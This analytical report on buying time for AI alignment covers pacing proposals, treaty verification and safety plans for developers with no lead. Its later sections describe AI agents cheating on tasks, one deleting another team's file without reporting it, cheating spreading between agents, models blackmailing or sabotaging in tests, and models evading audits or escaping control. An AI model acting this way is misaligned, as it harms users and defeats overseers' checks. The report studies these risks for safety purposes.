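If the missing ideas would take human researchers 20 years, a threefold speed-up from AI would still leave nearly seven years of work, and a hundredfold speed-up would leave between two and three months. But AI help may be hardest to use in conceptual work, because people can't easily check whether a new theory of alignment is right. A company could have a huge number of AI researchers producing plausible theories and still need years to find out which to trust.

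But the historical comparison is weak evidence. Alignment may not need a conceptual breakthrough, and much of the progress on chatbots came from trial and error. A developer can't know whether it needs a breakthrough until it has solved the problem, so it can't calculate in advance how long a pause has to be.

### Where the time can go

A developer's announced delay can also yield much less time than it appears to. Lifland reports median estimates of how much several measures would postpone dangerous capabilities, taken from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty.

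| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

By comparison, Lifland's modelling suggests that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The waits have a larger effect because the developer would repeat them with every new model.

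Even a real delay may help the wrong developer. Carlsmith calls using up a lead for safety "burning a lead". He writes that if a developer holds back after its lead is gone, it drops out of the race, and the remaining developers still pose the danger it wanted to avoid. The developer that dropped out could keep publishing safety research, but it couldn't make the others use it.

Ideas keep spreading during a slowdown. Carlsmith explains that better algorithms make any compute outside the restrictions more powerful, and that governments can monitor chips more easily than research. A slowdown may therefore become harder to maintain the longer it lasts.

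Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to halt AI progress and resume later from a worse position. He prefers to adjust the speed of progress to how well security and institutions are keeping up. This is a good argument against a pause with no plan for the extra time. It is less persuasive when a developer has a specific problem to solve, since the unsolved problem may be more dangerous than a rival catching up.

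### Risk removed per month

Greenblatt estimates the risk of AI takeover at 45 percent under Plan D, which needs no lead time, and about 20 percent under Plan C, which uses two to nine months. If the extra time accounted for the whole difference, each month would reduce the risk by roughly 2.8 to 12.5 percentage points.

By Lifland's estimates, moving from Plan D to Plan C lowers the risk by about 12 points per extra month. Moving from Plan C to Plan B lowers it by another 10 points but takes 11 to 23 extra months, which is less than one point a month.

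Diminishing returns can explain part of that drop, since researchers presumably do the most useful work first. But returns fall much more slowly in Gan's model, where briefly moving research compute to safety lowers the risk by about 6 points a month, and a 12-month pause followed by a replay still lowers it by an average of 5.

Willingness probably explains more, since a company that follows Plan C also takes the danger more seriously than one that follows Plan D. The sabotage in Plan B could also create new dangers. The calculation therefore doesn't show how much a developer would gain from an extra month if nothing else changed.

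These estimates and Gan's model roughly agree that the first months are worth several points each, but they don't independently confirm each other because they rely on judgements by overlapping groups of people. Developers could get some of the missing evidence by testing how well safety methods developed on one model work on its successors. Early research is worth more than the roadmap implies if the methods usually carry over, but developers should save more of their lead for later models if the methods usually fail.

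## Can governments or agreements create slack that companies lack?

Governments can create slack by making rivals slow down together, so that no company falls behind. Proposals published since late 2025 would provide from about two months to several decades of slack. None had become law by December 2026, and no rule in force guaranteed even one month of it.

How much time a proposal can gain depends mostly on who takes part. The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies could stop together for about a year before China caught up. A longer delay would require an agreement with China or some way of slowing its AI development.

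### The open letter and the White House Accord

In the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, employees asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for a slowdown, but not for the slowdown itself (quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The signers included Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI also endorsed the idea as a company, writing that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

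Dean Ball, one of the signers, wrote that most signers he knows want a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's", according to Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Suppose automated research would make progress ten times as fast as it is now, and a slowdown limits that to three times. Gains that take a year today would then take four months instead of five weeks. Safety researchers would have almost three more months, but would still have to work three times as fast as now to keep up.

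On 29 September, two months after the letter, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page text calls for four layers of checks, including outside evaluators and independent supervision by each company's board, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, so a company that ignored it would risk the president's anger but no legal penalty.

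Basu sums up the accord's terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord could make companies more careful, but it gives none of them a reason to expect its rivals to slow down. It mentions future "laws or regulations". Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

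Amodei had proposed three steps earlier that September. In the first, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, so that the evaluators could check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would not create extra time themselves, but rivals have little reason to rely on a promise to slow down if they can't check it.

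In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. The third step would extend coordination to authoritarian governments as far as possible, while the United States kept its export controls on China.

Competition law is an obstacle to the second step because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict supply. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed not to release stronger models for six months, customers would have fewer and older products to choose from, much as they would under a cartel. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

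Each company is still free to slow down on its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, but it has no assurance that the others will follow. A government could solve this by ordering all of them to wait, since a company that obeys the law isn't conspiring with its competitors. It could also exempt safety agreements from competition law, but the companies would then choose the terms and might present a pace that suits them commercially as a safety measure.

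### Amodei's outline of a law

In November, Amodei named five principles for American legislation. Companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies or testers they license would also examine the model, and every frontier developer would have to accept embedded evaluators. Slack could come from the other two principles, which are a speed limit on AI that improves AI and government power over the pace of frontier development.

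Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic's voluntary waiting period lasts 14 days.

Häggström considers the 14 days absurdly short. He imagines that six more generations of Claude separate today's models from the dangerous ones. Six waits of 14 days total 12 weeks, and six waits of 60 to 90 days total 12 to 18 months. But researchers could keep using older models in the meantime, and Lifland estimated the real delay from the longer wait at only about two months.

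Even that estimate assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could improve its models in steps too small to trigger a wait. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed a wait, instead of with its immediate predecessor.

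Amodei would also let the government block a model's release, and even its training and internal use, if the model poses an unacceptable risk and officials follow a defined procedure. This power could create much more time than the waiting period, since a model might stay blocked until its developer fixed the problem. But nobody can say in advance how long that would take, and officials would face the same ambiguous evidence that led Anthropic to abandon its own promise to stop.

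Lifland therefore expects the judgements to be disputed. He still wants the government to have the power, because he trusts it more than the companies to weigh the public's interest. For pacing, though, he prefers a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research. One possible cap would reserve 80 percent of a company's compute for customers and leave 20 percent for research.

An inspector could enforce such a cap without deciding whether any model is dangerous. If a company had been using 66 percent of its compute for research, and research speed follows the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, the cap would cut research to about 55 percent of its previous speed, so a year's progress would take 22 months. The company's growing stock of chips would gradually undo the effect unless the government tightened the cap. A cap also applies equally to careful and careless developers, and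 it would slow a company approaching a dangerous threshold but not stop it.

### Who would set the pace?

Axios reported in December that Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. The criticism has some merit. Large developers can afford evaluators and months of testing more easily than new competitors can, and their staff know the most about where to set technical limits. Leading companies would also benefit from a rule that kept others from overtaking them.

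But the waiting period would mainly burden companies with the strongest models, and a small company could still use an older one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes two other parts of the outline that weaken the charge. Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they have complied with the federal rules. A company seeking protection from competitors and lawsuits would usually ask for the opposite.

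Other critics object that company influence would make the rules too weak. Mowshowitz supports much of the outline but considers even Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate". Both objections are reasons to have an independent agency write the thresholds and publish its reasoning, but neither shows that a slowdown would be a mistake.

OpenAI also asked for common limits. In its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman argued that developers should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that the company had paused in September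 "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious developers don't fall behind.

OpenAI favours measuring capability by perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the word that actually comes next a one in ten chance has a perplexity of 10, while one that gives it a one in five chance has a perplexity of 5, so lower is better. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and gives a single number. But reinforcement learning can make a model far better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a developer could stay within a perplexity limit while its models became much more dangerous.

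Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. They say only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls their essay a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is fair to the proposal as published, because a limit that can always move and has no outside judge wouldn't restrain a company whose rival was close behind.

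President Trump has given little indication that he would sign a strong law. Bloomberg reported that he told foreign leaders on 19 November, "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Earlier that month he had told reporters he didn't mind guardrails, as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. A short pause by American companies might meet that condition, but a delay of several years would not, unless China paused too.

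Mowshowitz reports that Amodei answers the worry about China by supporting three bills to tighten chip controls and by arguing that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks many years are needed and considers America's lead far too short. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that America was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume as slowly as America could without losing.

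### A verified deal with China

The most detailed account of such a deal is the version of Plan A in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario, which postpones superintelligence by ten years. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year" (*First look*, 2026). Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as basically an arms control deal, in which each country can take its time because it knows the other isn't cutting corners.

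The plan has four principles:

- **Buy time.** The two governments forbid rapid bursts of progress driven by automated AI research.
- **Publish the research.** Developers disclose how they train their models and what they do to align them, while customers' conversations stay private.
- **Spread AI widely.** Several companies in several countries reach similar levels, so that no single project gains overwhelming power.
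- **Keep progress reversible.** If the deal collapses, the countries lose the computing power they have built since it began.

*Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains how the two governments would enforce it. They would start with new chips, which only a few companies can design and a few factories can make. Inspectors at those factories would ensure that chips go only to licensed customers. The governments would then trace existing chips by checking sales records and looking for large data centres, which are hard to hide because they need so much electricity. Nearly all of each country's chips would end up in data centres that the other country can inspect.

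The two countries each regulate their own companies, but they raise the permitted level of capability at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, they pause development at AI roughly as capable as the best human experts and use it under heavy guard to work on alignment. They can extend the pause if the work isn't finished.

Alexander says the equipment for monitoring what the chips are doing would take one or two years to develop. An agreement signed when AI research was about to become fully automated might therefore come too late, unless the equipment already existed. Harack (2025) argues more generally in *Verification for International AI Governance* that verification research done now would reduce the cost and the security concerns of later agreements. He finds workable ways to verify some agreements, but expects severe political difficulties with others, such as detailed rules for AI in mobile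 weapons. Plan A mostly avoids that problem by monitoring large data centres.

### Hidden chips and better algorithms

The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. A government that wanted to cheat might use the other 1.5 percent for a secret project. The world's AI computing capacity now grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the legal stock kept growing at that rate and the hidden stock didn't grow, the hidden share would fall to about 0.1 percent in three years.

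The secret project would still become more capable, because better algorithms let the same chips do more. Suppose the compute needed for a given result falls by two-thirds every year. After three years, the hidden 1.5 percent could do as much as 40 percent of the country's original stock could at the start, and in less than four years it could do as much as all of it. Hidden chips are therefore a manageable problem only if the agreement also slows algorithmic progress.

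A secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, according to the scenario's model of covert projects. This estimate is uncertain, and *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* presents the model as a current best guess and asks other researchers to extend it.

In an online discussion of the scenario, one critic argued that researchers will probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that restrictions on large data centres would not prevent this. The critic wanted governments to stop researchers from sharing advances, as the United States has done with sensitive radar technology, and objected that Plan A makes AI research public.

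One reply was that Plan A does try to slow algorithmic progress. Another was that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. Another participant pointed out that secrecy also wouldn't make an agreement between governments stable. If Chinese and American officials both watched the research, both governments would learn of the dangerous algorithm, and each could run it in secret.

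These replies don't remove the problem. Publishing research lets outsiders spot dangerous work, but it also gives any hidden project the best methods available. Inspectors can track chips much more easily than ideas, so an agreement becomes harder to enforce each time a new method lets a cheat use fewer chips. Alexander expects the deal to last a few decades at most, because someone could eventually train dangerous AI on hardware no larger than a university's.

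### If the deal collapses

Arms control agreements often end early. Alexander cites the nuclear agreement with Iran, which lasted barely two years, and the START treaties between the United States and Russia, which lasted decades before the last one expired in 2026. Plan A aims to finish the necessary safety work within ten to twenty years, partly because it doesn't expect the deal to last forever.

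If the deal collapsed, the world could be in more danger than before it. Tom Davidson, a researcher quoted in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, objects that the plan accumulates "dry tinder", meaning chips that companies could quickly switch to capability research once the rules were gone. If the number of chips grew 2.5 times a year, the world would have almost 100 times as many after five years. If research speed follows the square root of compute, research would then go about ten times as fast as when the deal began, and a transition that would have taken a year could take five weeks.

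The fourth principle is supposed to prevent this. Each country could hold a switch that disables the other's newest data centres. Alternatively, the countries could build these centres abroad, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without attacking the owner's territory. A government that broke the deal would be left with roughly the computing power it had at the start.

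It might be hard to get a government to agree to this or to carry out the threat. In the scenario, AI does most paid work by the later 2030s, so destroying the new data centres would wreck much of the economy. That prospect would give both governments a strong reason to keep the deal, but also a strong reason to disable the switches secretly. The destruction also would not erase better algorithms or the knowledge of how to train stronger models.

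One alternative is to limit the supply of chips and let algorithms improve. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* notes that this would leave less compute to fuel rapid AI progress and be easier to enforce. A contributor to the scenario guessed in the online discussion that it might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. But the world would forgo much of the economic growth that makes Plan A attractive, and safety researchers would have far less compute.

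### Would Washington and Beijing sign?

Friedman's main objection in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* is that the concessions that would attract China to Plan A are the ones Washington is least likely to accept. Plan A offers China access to American algorithms, time to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. But a deal that kept a decisive American advantage would look like containment to Beijing.

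Alexander thinks China could plausibly agree, since it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. But he says the story assumes a wise American government, so it doesn't answer the harder half of Friedman's objection. The formal models point to the same difficulty, since in Fudenberg and Koh's model the leader has to give up its lead to get joint restraint.

The concession may be smaller than it sounds. Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average, and theft could shorten that lead at any time. An American president who believed seven months was too little time to make superintelligence safe wouldn't expect the lead to reduce the danger, and so might see little loss in giving it up. A president who thought winning depended mainly on speed would consider it a larger concession.

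Daniel Kokotajlo, who also co-wrote the scenario, now prefers that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Because Chinese developers learn so much from American work, they would slow down somewhat even before any agreement. The United States would have to accept a shrinking lead in the meantime. Amodei's approach offers China less, but it leaves the United States in a stronger position if talks fail, because it keeps the export controls.

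### A treaty to stop

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation that has long warned of extinction from AI, published a draft treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, with no set end date, until it can continue safely. People could keep using existing AI systems that are safe. Lifland calls this option "Plan S".

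The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, roughly a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need monitoring. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a monitored facility. If each chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take five years to reach the ban's threshold, while a hidden cluster of 100,000 would take about seven hours.

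The treaty would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. This ban answers the objection about efficient algorithms more directly than Plan A does, but governments would have to monitor researchers as well as chips. Research on a better algorithm can look much like ordinary mathematics or software work, and a ban broad enough to stop it would also stop harmless projects. The draft presents its terms as technically sufficient at the time of writing, but acknowledges that new methods could weaken them and that the political will did not yet exist.

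A stricter variant would also dismantle the industry that makes AI chips. If the agreement then collapsed, countries would have much less computing power to resume the race with. But a hidden project would matter more. A country with 100,000 secret chips has little advantage in Plan A's world of billions of chips, but could have the most powerful AI project in the world if almost nobody else had any.

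The table compares the main proposals.

| Proposal | Whom it binds | What it limits | Who checks | Time gained | If it breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's outline of a law | Frontier developers in the United States | Use of new models for AI research; models with unacceptable risks | Government agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | About 2 months until full automation of AI research, from the wait alone | Companies resume with the models they have |
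| Altman and Brockman's limits | Every frontier developer | Capability relative to people | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Plan A | The United States and China, later others | Capability and the use of large data centres | Each country inspects the other | About 10 years | Each side can disable or destroy the other's newest data centres |
| Draft treaty | A coalition led by the United States and China | Training runs and dangerous research | International monitoring of chips and research | No fixed limit | Countries resume with the chips they have |

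### What is in force in December 2026

The American government reviews some frontier models before release under a framework that supports Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026. Participation is formally voluntary, and the government can get access up to 30 days before release. The framework is secret, and in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of policy advocates urged Trump to publish it. Companies can keep training and using a model internally during the review, so even a 30-day review need not slow their research.

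California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks but imposes no waiting period. The European Union's code of practice calls for evaluators to have enough time with a model, but it doesn't stop the developer from training the next one. The United States and China have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. After talks with Xi Jinping in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details.

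None of these measures limits the speed of capability research, so they guarantee no delay. Anthropic's 14-day wait and its pretraining delay do slow some research, but both are voluntary and neither applies to rival companies.

The American government has some power to act even without a law. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored 19 days later, on 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice. The government had no public standard for when it would intervene again or whether it would treat Anthropic's rivals the same way.

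## Does any plan work with no lead at all?

If there is no lead and nobody will stop, several plans can still lower the risk of AI takeover, but none would make the risk acceptable unless alignment turns out to be fairly easy.

In *Ten people on the inside*, published in January 2025, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research describes one strict standard for acceptable risk. A developer would want less than a 1 percent chance that its AI systems escape in their first year of use, and less than 5 percent even if the systems tried hard to get around its safety measures. These figures are far below the estimates of takeover risk for Plan D, which run from 45 to 90 percent, though escape isn't the same as takeover. Halving the lowest of those estimates would be a huge achievement, but it would still leave a risk above 20 percent.

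The zero-lead case is somewhat harsher than what happened in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic were about level that November, but both had stopped some of their work for weeks. If no developer will pause even that much, developers can only do safety work that doesn't slow them down, or that improves the product enough to make up for the delay.

### What is left of each plan

| Plan | What it loses | What is left |
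|---|---|---|
| Plan A and the draft treaty | The slowdown | Research transparency, and verification tools for a later agreement |
| Plan B | The American lead and the time it buys | Better security against theft |
| Plan C | The pause before the handoff | Safety research on earlier models, and the cheaper parts of the roadmap |
| Plan D | Nothing | A small team with limited compute |
| Plan E | Nothing | Attempts to build political will |
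| OpenAI's Superalignment strategy | Any assurance that researchers get their four years | AI help with safety research, if the company provides the compute |
| Google DeepMind's plan | Holding back a model until protections are ready | Training methods and tests that already exist |
| Hobbhahn's short-timeline plan | The three-month delay, and probably the costly effort to keep reasoning readable | Security, and cheap probes for deception |

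Without a lead, the plans with the lowest estimated risk lose the most, because most of their benefit comes from the slowdown. Companies can still run the tests in their own plans, but they lose their strongest response to a bad result. A test can still help if the developer can fix the problem quickly.

### Catching misalignment and trying again

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, from 2025, is a plan for developers who can't count on having much time. Its name comes from the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. The idea is that a developer may not know how to align a model reliably, but can still catch its failures and correct them. The process has seven steps:

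1. The developer starts with a pretrained model.
2. It fine-tunes the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, using ratings from people and other AI systems and rewards for good results.
3. At several points, researchers audit the model with many methods at once. They examine its internal workings, for example, and prompt it outside its usual role as an assistant.
4. If they find signs of misalignment, such as a model that only pretends to accept its training, they quickly look for an approximate cause.
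5. They rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary and try again, using what they have learned.
6. They repeat this until the model appears to be aligned. If it keeps failing in the same way, they change plans and explain as well as they can why alignment doesn't seem tractable.
7. They gradually put the model into use and keep watching it. A serious warning sign sends them back to step 4.

Anthropic gives a small example from its own work. Tests of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 found signs of reward hacking (cheating on a task to get a good score), and researchers partly fixed this by adjusting the fine-tuning.

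Anthropic expects that half a dozen good, largely independent audits would catch any dangerous misalignment in a system of roughly human-expert ability, so no single audit has to be reliable. It also expects the process to succeed after a fairly small number of attempts, though it says it isn't certain.

A developer with no lead can still audit and retrain a model during the time it would normally spend using the model internally before release, which is usually weeks or months. Six weeks is enough for three rounds of auditing and retraining if each round takes two weeks, but for only one if each audit alone takes 20 business days. Rivals also use their models internally before release, so the developer doesn't fall behind until it needs more time than they do.

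Events in 2026 suggest that there is slightly more room than this. OpenAI held back its largest reinforcement learning run for four to eight weeks that summer, long enough for two to four more two-week rounds. In November it was still level with Anthropic, which had also paused some work.

Repeating fine-tuning after a failure also uses compute. Suppose fine-tuning takes 40 percent of the compute needed to train a model, and each failure wastes half of that. Five failures would double the compute needed to train the model.

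A long series of failed audits also makes an eventual pass less trustworthy. The table assumes that aligned models always pass the audits, that 2 percent of misaligned models also pass, and that the developer uses the first model that passes.

| Chance that an attempt produces an aligned model | Average number of attempts until one passes | Chance that the model that passes is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
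| 50% | 2 | 2% |
| 5% | 14 to 15 | 28% |
| 1% | 34 | 66% |

The audits are equally good in every row. But a developer that has failed twenty times is probably in one of the lower rows, so it should be more suspicious of a model that finally passes than of one that passed the first time. By then it will also have fallen behind and will badly want to believe the result.

Audits can also become less reliable if researchers keep changing the training until a model passes, because they may end up selecting a model that is good at evading the tests. Anthropic thinks a developer with excellent versions of every audit might repeat this process thousands of times without serious problems. With only two or three audits, even a handful of repeats could produce a dangerous model that passes. Researchers can test the audits by deliberately building a misaligned model to get past them. If it passes, the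 audits need work, but catching it is only weak evidence of safety because a model can be misaligned in many other ways.

At step 6, a developer that has to "change plans" but can't slow down may have no option except to restrict its use of a model it distrusts. Anthropic acknowledges that aligning such a model could be extremely slow and expensive, and that its plan would then work only if competitors and regulators gave developers as much time as they needed.

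Competition also affects how a developer responds to ambiguous evidence. Anthropic considers it prudent to investigate more risks, and more deeply, when other developers aren't already taking much greater risks. This makes sense for a company worried about careless rivals, but the same warning sign may get less attention in a close race.

Even if the process works, it covers only early systems. Its two main assumptions are that developers can align a model and that they can detect when they have failed. Anthropic expects both to weaken once models reason much better than people, and hopes that trustworthy AI researchers will have found better methods by then.

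### Ten people in an unwilling company

The bumpers plan assumes that the company wants to find problems. Shlegeris considers a company that pays lip service to AI risk, but where only ten employees take misalignment seriously. These employees have some freedom to start their own projects, but little influence. They can keep working only as long as the company finds it easier to leave them alone than to fire them, so their measures must use little compute and make almost no work for anyone else.

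The ten could gather concrete evidence of danger, or do alignment research to make a model they feel as comfortable as possible trusting with decisions. They could also run some safeguards designed for a model that may be misaligned, as long as most of the complexity stays within their own team.

Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten having 3 percent of the company's compute, which several readers thought was far too much. At a company that spends $50 billion a year on compute, as OpenAI planned to in 2026, 3 percent would be $1.5 billion a year, or $150 million for each of the ten. Even OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly got only 1 to 2 percent.

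One reader started from 1 percent, based on ten people out of a thousand researchers, then lowered the estimate to 0.3 percent because the company would consider their work less useful than other research. The reader thought the resulting $150 million would still be enough for useful safety work.

The same reader objected more strongly to the idea that the ten could avoid inconveniencing their colleagues, and thought there were "approximately zero useful things" they could do without making someone's work harder. Even finding out how a system works means interrupting the people who run it, and changing it risks breaking something. Other readers said the company might stop sharing information between teams, avoid hiring people who worry about misalignment, or give its most important project to a small group that excludes the ten.

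These objections suggest that the choice of people matters a lot. Shlegeris agreed that at least some of the ten would need unusual political skill. He also usually advises people not to leave a company with very few safety staff, although his advice depends on their skills.

Careful companies can help a careless one by doing safety research it can use. If a careless company leads, Shlegeris suggests that the careful companies behind it should perhaps put this research ahead of reducing the risks from their own models. If several companies are level and some are careless, he thinks the worried staff at a careless company should concentrate on preventing a catastrophe there, since people elsewhere can do research that benefits everyone.

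Suppose four companies are tied. Three of them each have a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the fourth has a 50 percent chance. If the risks are independent, the total risk is 57 percent. If the three careful companies each cut their own risk to 1 percent, the total falls only to 51 percent. If they instead help the careless company halve its risk, the total falls to 36 percent, but they can do this only if they can offer methods it is willing to use.

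### Methods that rivals would adopt anyway

Alignment methods with a low safety tax could spread without any agreement, because even a company in a close race has little reason to refuse them. A method that is slightly better but takes three months would be useless to a company that won't wait.

Some recent methods need very few resources. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional situations in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime to protect itself or achieve its goal. Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, misbehaved in 22 percent of these tests on average.

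The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar situations, which reduced the rate only to 15 percent. When the examples also included careful reasoning about why the AI should behave well, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with nearly three times as much training text, it fell to about 1 percent.

The researchers got the same result with a much smaller set of different examples, in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. This set had 3 million tokens, roughly the length of two dozen novels, compared with 85 million for the examples that resembled the test. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how it wants Claude to act), the model still misbehaved 19 percent of the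 time.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well, and its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. The reader of Dickens's essay who suggested writing such stories had expected a weaker result. In related work, Anthropic found that training models on documents about their intended values before the usual alignment training substantially reduced misbehaviour.

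The training itself takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed to build a frontier model. The researchers' time and their many failed experiments cost more, but Anthropic has published the methods, so its rivals can avoid much of that expense. A careful company could pass methods like these on to a careless one.

### Different safety under the same pressure

Competing models misbehave at different rates, which suggests that competition doesn't force every developer to neglect safety equally. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The tests cover 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent had to free up shared storage space. It deleted a large file that another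 team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

The table combines Gray Swan's results with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker.

| Developer and model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
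| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google, Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google, Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| SpaceXAI, Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

All these companies compete for many of the same customers, yet their models cheat at different rates, so competition doesn't force them all to the same level of safety. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least and was roughly tied for first on Epoch AI's capability index, so whatever OpenAI did to reduce cheating didn't stop the company from staying at the frontier.

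This doesn't show that every kind of safety needs little slack. Customers dislike agents that delete other people's files, so developers have a commercial reason to prevent it. They have much less reason to fix a problem that would appear only in a future model powerful enough to take over. Differences in care between companies can't explain all the results, since the rates for Google's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent. OpenAI may also have needed some slack to achieve its low rate. A few weeks earlier, it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers worried about the model's persistence.

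Even at the lowest rate, 0.8 percent, a company that ran a million such tasks would see 8,000 cases of cheating, though the scenarios are probably more tempting than most real work. The problem isn't limited to a few developers either. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it had found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations.

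### Will good behaviour carry over to stronger models?

Safety methods that need little time or compute may fix only the behaviour that researchers test. Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on situations like those in their test improved its score on that test but not its results in separate, broader audits. They call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some of this training, almost never used blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

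The advice examples did better in broader tests, so alignment training can carry over. But Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two findings, both from Anthropic, are compatible. Some training carries over, but researchers can't yet reliably predict which.

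A model that behaves well in one setting can behave badly in another, even if it has become no more capable. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with more than 20,000 AI agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When they saw that the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent cheated.

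Cheating also spread to other tasks. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were given a new problem with no record of anyone else's work, and 70 percent of them cheated, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen only an empty record. Vaid found that labelling a cheat as rejected did little to stop other agents from copying it. A developer that tests its agents one at a time could therefore miss cheating that spreads when they work as a team.

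Much stronger models raise further problems. Today's models mostly have no realistic chance of gaining lasting control, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do if they had one. Researchers can simulate the opportunity, but a more capable model is more likely to recognise the simulation. People will also find it harder to judge a stronger model's work, and may reward a convincing mistake or a successful deception during training.

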